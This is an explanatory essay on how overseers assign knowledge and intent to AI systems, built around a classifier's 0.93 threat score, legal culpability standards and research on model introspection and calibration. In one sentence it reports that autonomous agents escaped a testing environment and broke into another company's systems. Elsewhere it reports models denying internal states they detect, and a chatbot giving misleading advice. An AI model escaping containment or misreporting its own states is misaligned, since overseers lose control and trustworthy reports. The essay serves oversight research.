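# How overseers assign knowledge and intent to AI systems that disclaim beliefs

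## Overseers, confidence scores and the mental states the law asks about

Courts tie responsibility for many kinds of harm to what a person knew, foresaw or intended. These concepts are hard to apply when the decisive information was inside an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and harder still when the system or its maker issues a disclaimer stating that the system has no beliefs, knowledge or intentions. Overseers are the auditors, regulators and courts that must still reach a judgement about the system or the people behind it.

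In an invented case, a messaging service screens its accounts for threats of violence using a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, bought from another company. The classifier gives each account a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the service sends every account above 0.90 to a queue for human review. One account scores 0.93 and enters the queue. Nobody acts on it, and nineteen days later the account holder attacks a person named in the messages. The classifier's maker then tells investigators that its system "believes" nothing and only produces classifications with a score. The case resembles suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, overruled recommendations to alert police, an allegation the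 company denies.

An overseer who asks who knew about the danger is asking two questions. The first is whether the classifier itself had a mental state, such as a belief that the account holder was dangerous. The second is whose mental state matters legally, which could be that of the reviewer who never opened the file, the manager who chose 0.90, the service as a company, or the maker. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. A court can hold the service liable without deciding anything about the classifier, and an auditor can find that a classifier tracks danger very well in a case where no person is liable.

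### How a classifier arrives at 0.93

Google's *Logistic regression*, a page of its machine-learning course, describes the simplest version of the calculation. The program turns the input into numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to a constant called the bias:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The sum z is the raw output, and it can take any value. A second formula, the sigmoid function, squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

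y = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the bias is −3.0, and the classifier adds 2.8 for an explicit threat, 1.5 for mention of a weapon and 1.29 for threats on several different days. The raw output is then 2.59, which the sigmoid converts to 0.93. The raw output is also the natural logarithm of the odds, which here are about 13 to 1. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the scores fit a large set of examples that people have labelled. Modern classifiers replace the weighted sum with a neural network of many layers, but they often still use a sigmoid to produce the final score.

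A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the value above which a person or program acts. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails that score 0.99 and 0.51 for spam. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while 0.95 sends only the first. The right choice depends on which mistake is worse. If the messaging service had chosen 0.95, its classifier would still have produced the same 0.93, but no reviewer would have seen it. The threshold is therefore evidence about the people who chose it, whatever one thinks about the software.

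It also matters what the score measures. OpenAI's moderation model for developers scores content in each of several categories, and its guide includes a still from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence. That score is reasonable because the category covers any content that depicts violence. Threatening harassment is a separate category. Similarly, a score of 0.93 for "threat" means that the messages resemble messages that people labelled as threats. It doesn't measure whether the sender will attack someone, which the classifier in the example was not trained to predict.

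Makers do not describe these numbers consistently either. In its course, Google interprets a spam score of 0.932 as a 93.2% probability. OpenAI calls its scores the model's "confidence", and a forum post titled *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* quotes earlier OpenAI documentation warning that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". Whether a classifier's scores can be read as probabilities depends on its calibration, meaning how closely the scores match real frequencies, and on how rare true threats are.

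OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what one large company does once a threshold is crossed. Classifiers and other automated tools flag an account, and trained staff then read the flagged material in context, because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case, and the company notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. Each time software hands a case to staff, a person can acquire actual knowledge, meaning real awareness of a fact. In the messaging example, the flag reached the queue but no reviewer read it.

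### When a language model states its confidence

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can also give a confidence score. Asked about the account, it might write that it is 93% sure the messages are a threat. This figure looks like the classifier's but is produced differently. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can calculate a confidence score from those probabilities or ask the model to state one, in which case the score is itself generated text. Studies have reached different conclusions about which is more reliable. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking can depend on how researchers compare the two, even when the answers are identical.

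In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied where a model's stated confidence comes from. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internals outsiders can inspect, and had it rate its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. A confidence signal appeared in the model's internal activity at the position just after the answer, and only later at the position where the model writes its rating. To check that this signal carried confidence, they transplanted the activity at the earlier position from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The signal also explained variation in the ratings that token probabilities did not, so the ratings reflected more than how fluently the model had produced the answer.

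For an overseer, the practical difference is that the classifier's score can't disagree with its decision, because the same 0.93 determines whether the account gets flagged. A language model's "93%" is a report, which can differ from the internal signal behind it. Kumaran and colleagues tested three fairly small models, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the details may differ in larger systems.

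### The ladder of mental states

American criminal law grades blame by state of mind. The usual reference is section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which sets out four levels of culpability. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, drafted the Code as a template for state legislatures. Some states adopted it closely. For example, the culpability section in the *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* follows section 2.02 almost word for word.

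| Mental state | What section 2.02 requires | An example at the messaging service |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | A manager who wants the victim hurt deletes the flag so that nobody interferes |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that a circumstance exists, or that a result is practically certain | A reviewer reads the plan, is sure the attack will happen, and closes the file anyway |
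| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A manager who knows that ignored flags have ended in violence stops staffing the queue to save money |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | A manager never checks whether anyone reads the queue |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from the conduct or care expected of a law-abiding or reasonable person. Proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies the requirement for a less culpable one, so a prosecutor who proves knowledge has also proved recklessness. The mental state can also determine the offence. Under the Code's homicide article, which Open Casebook reproduces, a killing is murder if committed purposely or knowingly, usually manslaughter if committed recklessly, and negligent homicide if committed negligently.

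Section 2.02(7) also lets a court find knowledge of a fact when a person is aware of a high probability that the fact exists, unless the person actually believes that it does not. A score of 0.93 looks like a high probability, but nobody is aware of it if the queue is unread. An unread queue does not always protect the service, though, because courts recognise wilful blindness. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that prosecutors can sometimes prove a mental state by showing that the defendant deliberately avoided learning the facts. They could argue this if the company had told staff to leave the queue unread so that it would never "know".

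The other provision, section 2.01(3), matters because the service's fault lies in what it failed to do. Under the Code, an omission on its own is a crime only if the definition of the offence expressly covers it or the law otherwise imposes a duty to act. A reviewer who understood everything may therefore have committed no offence in a place where no law requires a service to warn anyone.

Civil law, under which victims sue for compensation, requires less. It makes wide use of constructive knowledge, which is knowledge the law attributes to a party that ought to have had it. Because the flag sat in the service's own queue and a competent operator would have read it, a court may treat the service as if it had. Negligence claims depend largely on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable operator could have expected this kind of harm from this kind of lapse. A plaintiff can show that without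 proving that anyone had heard of this particular account. Intent is also broader in civil law than in everyday use. Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* that a court can find intent where the defendant knew with substantial certainty that harm would follow, even if the defendant didn't want it. The maker's disclaimer is irrelevant to most of these claims, since they concern what people should have known and done.

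### Whose mental state the law counts

AI systems are not legal persons, so nobody can sue them or charge them with a crime. Idaho wrote this into statute in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) counts at least nine US state legislatures that have enacted or introduced such laws. Their sponsors want to stop companies from shifting liability onto software. Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from bearing liability and declare them all nonsentient (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). A Kentucky proposal would confirm that nobody can use AI as a shield from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

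The Regulatory Review's article objects that the state laws close a scientific question with no expiry date or mechanism for review. That objection has force against a clause on sentience but much less against one on liability, because a legislature can decide who pays without deciding what goes on inside a machine. Gervais and Nay make the same distinction, separating status (whether an entity is a legal person, with rights and standing) from attribution, which covers intent, reliance and responsibility.

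Attribution here mainly means a rule that counts one party's act or mental state as another's. The *Model Penal Code* includes corporations among "persons" where relevant, but a corporation has no mind to examine, so courts impute an employee's knowledge to it or, as Gervais and Nay note, add together what several employees knew. If a reviewer had read the file, a court could treat the service as knowing what the reviewer knew. But only a classifier registered the threat, and a classifier is not an employee. To find actual knowledge, a court must either identify a human who had it or accept that a state of the company's software can be a state of the company. Otherwise, it has to rely on what the company ought to have known.

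### What each overseer decides, and on what evidence

A court decides whether one side has proved the mental state that the charge or claim requires. Direct proof is rare, so courts usually infer intent from conduct and circumstances. Parties to a lawsuit can compel documents and testimony, so the useful evidence in the messaging case would be the queue logs, the staffing decisions, the emails about the threshold and the recollections of the people who wrote them, and nearly all of it would concern humans.

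Regulators decide whether a company broke a rule and what should follow. A New York law of October 2026 on companion chatbots lets the state attorney general sue a developer over prohibited behaviour towards children, and the penalties can include damages, shutting the chatbot down and destroying data (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Regulators often start with little evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) treats the outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator, who sees only inputs, outputs and other observable behaviour. Anything more requires the provider's cooperation. A company that deploys someone else's model has grey-box access, meaning it holds the logs and settings but not the model's internals. The maker usually has white-box access, which also covers the weights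 and training data.

So in the messaging case, the party issuing the disclaimer is also the party best placed to test it. This imbalance grows over time because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe, a model's internal activity during a run is rarely stored and providers update models without notice. Months after the attack, the 0.93 score probably survives in a log, but the activity that produced it is lost unless the maker can regenerate it, which requires both the original input and that version of the classifier.

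Auditors, who check a system or a company's controls against a standard, are the overseers most likely to ask about the model itself, for instance whether its statements contradict its internal activity. What they can find out depends on their access to the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying their size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see. For measuring unequal treatment of two groups, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than greater access did. For detecting lies by four large language models, access mattered more, and the decisive gain came from the first level of access that included the hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output.

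Auditors seldom get that far. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Demand for such work is still growing. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

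An overseer who asks about the system itself needs a test for whether it believes something, and can choose among three. Under the behavioural criterion, a system believes something if attributing that belief to it predicts its outputs and actions well. Under the representational criterion, it believes something if an internal state carries that content and the system uses the state to produce its outputs. Under the functional criterion, a system or an organisation believes or knows something if one of its states links evidence to action the way belief or knowledge does, so the inquiry covers the queue and the absent reviewer as well as the classifier.

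## What a system's denial of beliefs proves

Whether a disclaimer lets an overseer skip all three tests depends on who issued it and what it covers. A chatbot may output "I have no beliefs", a maker may write in its documentation that the output is only a score, or a company may tell users in its terms of use not to rely on the output. In the messaging case, only the maker denied anything, because a classifier outputs a number and can't comment on itself.

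### Disclaimers written by companies

The people who write a system's documentation can know how it computes a score and which examples they trained it on. If they write that 0.93 measures resemblance to labelled threats, not the chance of an attack, an auditor can check that against the training data. The document also suggests that the maker knew the score's limits, and a service that received the document will struggle to argue that it read 0.93 as a 93% chance of violence. But the fact that a system only produces scores doesn't prove that it has no beliefs. Brains only produce electrical and chemical signals, yet people have beliefs. Whether a score can amount to a belief depends on what a belief is, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

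Terms of use reveal even less about the system, since a company writes them to limit its responsibility to customers. They can affect whether it was reasonable for a customer to rely on the system. They can also count against the company, because a warning that the output may be wrong suggests that somebody there foresaw errors.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal ruled on a company's attempt to separate itself from its software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. According to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the chatbot suggested that a customer could claim the reduced fare after travelling, and linked to an Air Canada page that contradicted this. The airline refused a refund. It admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but, according to Business Law Today,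 argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its site.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. Air Canada had in effect argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own conduct. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website (Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Some statutes now rule out the airline's argument.

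The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the tribunal had to find a duty of care, a misleading statement, negligence in making it, reliance by the customer and a resulting loss. None of these depends on what the chatbot believed. The airline was negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, puts the damages at $650.88. A clear warning in the chat window might have weakened Moffatt's case on reliance, but it would not have made the chatbot a separate party. The ruling has limited authority. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as a small step from existing law on pre-programmed tools.

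### The argument from self-report

A chatbot's own denial invites a different argument, which has three premises:

1. The system says that it has no beliefs.
2. The system has access to whether it has beliefs.
3. What it says reports what it accesses.
4. Therefore, the system has no beliefs.

People accept what others say about their own states every day. A patient who says her headache has gone is normally right, because she can feel whether it has gone and speaks accordingly. A recording of the same words would not be evidence that anyone's headache had gone. A chatbot's denial that it has beliefs is good evidence only if the chatbot, like the patient, can tell whether it has them and answers accordingly.

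### What chatbots deny, and how consistently

Researchers have mostly asked chatbots about consciousness, experience or preferences, not about beliefs. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reviewed philosophical theories of belief and concluded that most require no conscious experience. On one common view, believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A system could meet that definition and still correctly deny having feelings. The statement "As an AI, I am not conscious" in a log therefore doesn't show an overseer that the system denies having beliefs.

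The denials also change with the wording of the question. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions, about consciousness. The finished model answered no to "Are you conscious?" in 23 of 25 runs, but yes in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When asked for a one-word answer without hedging, a request that favours neither side, it denied being conscious 15 times and claimed to be conscious 9 times.

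Larger commercial models vary too. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each conversation began with a request that the model choose a creative-writing prompt for its own enjoyment, and ended with a survey about what the writing had been like. Of the 115 models, 84 issued denials in at most a quarter of conversations at each stage. But GPT-5.1 issued them in 5% of conversations at the start and 85% in the survey, and Kimi K2.5 went from 2.5% to 100%.

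In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) produced the opposite shift by instructing models to focus on their own focusing. Six of the seven models tested never reported subjective experience when asked without preparation, but did so in 66% to 100% of runs after the instruction. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, reported it every time in both conditions. Someone who wants a denial or an affirmation can often get it by choosing the prompt.

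On the ordinary understanding, a sincere assertion expresses a belief that what is asserted is true. A system that sincerely asserts "I have no beliefs" therefore has at least one, and its statement is false. If the output is not a sincere assertion, it may still be true, just as a sign reading "This sign has no beliefs" is true. But readers know the sign's statement is true because of what they already know about signs, and they would likewise need evidence beyond the system's denial to know whether that denial is true.

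A defender of the argument can reply that instruments report facts without believing them. A printer displays "no paper" because a sensor detects the empty tray and triggers the message. A chatbot's denial could be evidence in the same way if something in the system detected beliefs, or their absence, and controlled the answer. The argument then depends only on whether the system can detect this and whether the detection controls the answer, and researchers can test both.

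### Whether models have access to their own states

Philosophers use the term privileged access for the special way people know their own minds. Tests for it in language models can easily mislead. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly named its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Although this looked like introspection, other researchers showed that the model was relying on cues in the sentence that any reader could use.

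In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Llama 70B, a Meta model, to answer questions about its own behaviour in hypothetical cases, such as what the second character of its response would be. They then trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same kind of facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, by 49.4% to 36.6%.

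The advantage disappeared on harder questions. Models did no better than a simple guess at predicting features of their long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama itself at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found that models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical tracked their own internal probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities, according to a summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

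Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, instead changed the model's internal activity directly. Lindsey first recorded the pattern of activity that a word such as "dust" produces in Claude, Anthropic's family of models, then added that pattern while the model answered a question about whether it detected an "injected thought". At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never falsely claimed to detect one. Lindsey warns that the rest of what the models wrote, such as descriptions of how the injection felt, may be invented.

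In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel offer a more modest explanation. They added trials in which, without altering the model's internal activity, they used the prompt to tell it that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, often labelled these trials as injections too. The models could not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart even when offered both as answers. They may therefore detect that something is unusual without detecting that anyone has altered their internal activity. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) likewise argues that models can notice an anomaly without being able to identify the injected concept.

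Claude was not available for this stricter test, and Lindsey found the ability strongest in the most capable models, so newer systems may do better. But all these experiments concern particular states, such as an injected concept or the next word. None tests whether a model can tell if it has beliefs at all.

### Whether the answer follows what the model detects

A model can deny something it has detected. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default the model denied any injection, although the researchers found clear signs of detection in its intermediate layers that faded in the final layers. When they gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

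*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) identifies part of the cause. In Gemma 3 27B, "no" is the default answer, and evidence of an injection has to suppress the internal features that produce it. The researchers suspected that training models to refuse requests and to deny having thoughts also held back accurate reports. When they removed the direction in the model's internal activity that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

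A denial can be weak evidence even when a model has some access. Suppose an injection is as likely as not. Before the change, the model answered "no" in every trial without an injection and in 89.2% of trials with one, so a "no" raises the probability that there was no injection from 50% to only about 53%. After the change, a "no" raises it to about 72%. A "yes" is much stronger evidence both before and after the change. Besides hiding access, training made the model's answers depend on whether there had been an injection. The base model, before its training as an assistant, claimed to detect injections about 40% of the time either way.

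Šekrst traced the wording of consciousness denials to a particular stage of training. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a collection of 383 billion tokens that developers used for an earlier family of models. In Dolma, a later collection that includes chatbot transcripts, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens. In the small set of example dialogues used to train OLMo 2 to act as an assistant, the rate is about 2,664 per billion. A later stage trained the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, and roughly halved its remaining claims to be conscious. Nobody in this process could check the answers against the model's internal states, so the training would have produced the same denials even if they were false.

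Developers also write down how they want their models to describe themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave, and *James Diacoumis's Shortform* reports a revision that encourages them to express uncertainty about being conscious instead of denying it. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Šekrst notes that it also asks the model to express uncertainty, and Fortune (2026) quotes the company's own uncertainty about whether Claude has "some kind of consciousness or moral status". Guideline text quoted in *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* allows that Claude may be unsure whether its introspective reports are accurate. By revising such a document, a developer can change what its next model says about itself without learning anything new about the model. An uncertain answer can be as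 much a product of training as a firm denial, and either is better evidence of the developer's choices than of the model's states.

Researchers disagree about whether trained denials conceal anything. Berg and colleagues found features inside Llama 3.3 70B associated with deception and role-play, and adjusted them after giving the model their self-focusing instruction. The model produced claims of consciousness in 96% of runs when the features were weakened and 16% when they were strengthened. They suggest that the denials, rather than the claims, may be role-play. Šekrst replies that the result links the answers to features for deception, not to any experience the answers describe. The objection seems right, and Berg and colleagues accept that their intervention may have partly undone the training to deny.

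Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked open models of up to 120 billion parameters more than a hundred questions, then used classifiers trained on the models' internal activity to check whether the answers hid a different belief. The models consistently denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. This gives some support to a denial of sentience. The method could never support a denial of belief, though, because a classifier that confirmed that a model believes itself not to be sentient would have found a belief.

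A model's reports can be worthless on one topic and informative on another, so an overseer has to judge them topic by topic. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, a trained assistant's stated confidence fell when they transplanted the internal signal behind it. DeTure's broader conclusion, that a model trained to misdescribe its own states cannot be trusted to report accurately on anything else, therefore goes too far.

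### When a self-report deserves weight

*Towards Evaluating AI Systems* (2023) called the outputs of language models "currently spurious as self-reports", but proposed research that might make them informative. The later experiments suggest what an overseer should ask for before giving a report weight:

- **Stability.** The answer stays the same when an examiner rewords the question or builds a false assumption into it. OLMo 2 failed this test. It also claimed consciousness four times as often when Šekrst removed the hidden formatting that marks an assistant's turn.
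- **An advantage over outsiders.** The model reports its state more accurately than another system can with the same visible evidence, as in the comparison by Binder and colleagues.
- **Dependence on the state.** Changing the internal state changes the report while the prompt stays the same. Šekrst adds that the examiner must identify the state by something other than its tendency to produce that report. Otherwise the experiment may only have located the machinery that produces the sentence.
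- **Known error rates.** The examiner has measured how often "yes" and "no" are wrong in cases where the truth is known.

Human reports meet these conditions on some topics but not others. People's reports of sensation vary with the strength of the stimulus, but people also confidently give mistaken explanations of their own choices. Among language models' reports, those about confidence and injected concepts have the best experimental support, but even these are unreliable.

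Testing a system's denial of belief also requires an examiner to decide first what counts as a belief. The examiner needs that definition to change the system's beliefs and see whether its answer changes, or to measure how often its denials are wrong. But an examiner who has the definition can look for beliefs directly and has little need of the denial.

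## When a confidence score amounts to belief or knowledge

A lawyer for the victim in the messaging case could argue that the classifier was 93% confident of a threat, so it believed there was one, and that since the threat was real, it knew. This argument treats the confidence score as a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability), the credence as a belief, and the belief as knowledge. A score of 0.93 isn't enough on its own to justify any of these steps.

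### From score to credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a particular proposition, so an overseer first has to find out which proposition the score is about. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide defines each score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in a given category.

Credences in different propositions must also fit together. Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* describes the usual requirement, probabilism, under which a person's degrees of confidence should obey the rules of probability. Someone who is 93% confident of a threat should be 7% confident that there is none. A classifier with two labels meets this requirement automatically, because its two scores always sum to 1. Overlapping categories allow a real test. All graphic violence is violence, so an image should never score higher for graphic violence than for violence. OpenAI's war-film example is consistent, with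 scores of 0.38 for graphic violence and 0.86 for violence.

A credence should also stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) examined guard models, which screen the text going into and out of chatbots, and found that their safety scores shifted when researchers paraphrased the text. The scores therefore depended partly on phrasing. The shifts were larger in smaller models.

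### Calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every score p, the share of cases with that score that are real threats is also p:

P(threat | score = p) = p

Researchers usually measure departures from this with the expected calibration error. They sort N predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin b, which holds n_b predictions, they compare the average confidence with the share that were correct, then average the gaps:

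ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 55 are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.10 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, so the expected calibration error is their average, 0.075.

Good calibration isn't enough to make a confidence score a credence, or degree of belief. An insurer's table of death rates can be very well calibrated, but nobody thinks the table believes anything. Poor calibration doesn't rule out a credence either, since people are often overconfident in their beliefs. Calibration matters because people can use it to decide whether to adopt a score as their own degree of belief.

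*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident, with calibration errors from 0.13 to 0.37. The worst calibrated, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 85% of the harmless items, so its error was 0.73 on harmless content but only 0.03 on harmful content. OLMo 2 7B had one of the lowest errors but missed 54% of the harmful items, so a low calibration error does not prove that a system detects what it should.

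Specialised systems tend to be better calibrated. Hu's guard models had an average calibration error of about 0.13 on tests that did not overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an error of 0.043 for a guard model that outputs only a label. But even among guard models, accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in its comparison, had a high rate of wrong answers given with more than 90% confidence.

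The confidence that language models state in words has similar problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a leading model to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open research problems in mathematics. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved 10% of the problems. It tended to give higher estimates to the problems it later resolved, so the estimates were useful for ranking but not as probabilities. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. When *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models, the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

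Makers can often correct overconfidence easily. In temperature scaling, they divide the classifier's raw output by a constant, chosen using test data, before converting it to a score. The constants that best fitted Hu's models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Dividing the messaging classifier's raw output of 2.59 by the lowest and highest of these would reduce its score from 0.93 to 0.72 and 0.57 respectively. In Hu's tests, the correction cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any of the models' decisions or the ranking of items by score.

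OpenAI once warned developers not to treat its moderation scores as probabilities. Its announcement *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) stated that the new scores "more accurately represent the probability" of a policy violation. But the current guide says that OpenAI continues to upgrade the model and that customers who rely on the scores may need to recalibrate. An auditor therefore needs calibration results for the version that produced the disputed score.

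### The base rate

Calibration holds only for a population like the one in the test. Half of Hu's items were harmful, but genuine threats are rare on a real messaging service. Suppose the service has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which contain real threats, and the classifier flags 90% of those 100 and 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 90 | 10 | 100 |
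| No threat | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or about 0.9%, are right. The classifier is still useful because an account picked at random has a 0.01% chance of containing a threat, and a flag multiplies that chance by about 89. It makes sense for a reviewer to open a flagged file even though it is almost certainly harmless.

The same arithmetic applies to the score of 0.93. If the maker calibrated it on a test set that was half threats, its odds of 0.93 to 0.07, or about 13.3 to 1, measure how strongly the messages point towards a threat. To find the odds on the real service, the auditor multiplies this figure by the odds that any account contains a threat:

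(0.93 / 0.07) × (100 / 999,900) ≈ 0.00133

An account that scores 0.93 on the balanced scale has about a 0.13% chance, or 1 in 750, of containing a threat on the real service. This assumes that the service's threats and harmless messages resemble those in the test set. The chance is lower than the 0.9% for flags in general because 0.93 is only just above the threshold of 0.90, and most correct flags have higher scores. An account would need a score above 0.99999 on that scale to have a 93% chance of containing a threat on the real service.

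Expected calibration error can hide this problem. Flagged accounts are only 1% of accounts, so even if their scores are too high by nearly 1, they add only about 0.01 to the total. A maker could report a low overall error on real traffic while almost every flag was wrong. An auditor should ask for the share of flags that are correct, measured on the service itself.

### Threatening messages and actual attacks

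Even a corrected probability that an account contains a threat describes only the account's content, not how likely its holder is to attack someone. Similarly, OpenAI's category "self-harm/intent" covers text in which a speaker expresses an intention to self-harm. The score doesn't measure whether the speaker has that intention or will act on it. The scores alleged in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, are of this kind.

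Calculating the probability of an attack from the probability that a message is a threat requires knowing how often people who write such messages act on them. If 1 in 200 do, the chance of an attack would be only about 0.5%, even if the 93% were right for the real service. With the probability of a threat corrected to 0.13%, it would be about 1 in 150,000. A maker could train a classifier to predict attacks directly, but would need records of who later attacked someone, and there are few such cases.

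### From credence to belief

People talk about belief as all or nothing. A juror either believes that the defendant was there or doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* calls this full belief, to distinguish it from degrees of belief. The simplest way to connect full belief to degrees of belief is a threshold. Silva quotes the philosopher Richard Foley's proposal that believing something is just being sufficiently confident that it is true. The related Lockean thesis, which Foley named after John Locke, is that it is rational to believe something exactly when it is rational to have a sufficiently high credence in it. Philosophers agree that the threshold is between 0.5 and 1, but agree on little else about it.

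The service chose the classifier's threshold of 0.90 to decide which files deserve a reviewer's time, not to mark the point at which a score amounts to belief. That choice depends on costs. Hu found that OLMo 2 7B, which missed most harmful content, was the cheapest moderator when harmful content made up 5% of traffic or less, unless a miss cost much more than a false alarm. A security guard who searches every tenth bag doesn't believe that every tenth bag contains a weapon. Likewise, a flag shows that the score was high enough to justify review, which can happen at a credence far below any plausible threshold for belief.

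The Lockean thesis also faces the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If that is enough for belief, it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. Someone who combines these beliefs should conclude that every ticket will lose, but they know that one will win.

The service's queue works like this lottery. Each flagged account is about 99.1% likely to be harmless. If a credence above 0.99 counts as belief, a manager who knows the figures can rationally believe that each flagged account, taken individually, is harmless, while knowing that about 90 of the accounts contain threats. So "We believed this account was harmless" and "you knew there were real threats in the queue" can both be true.

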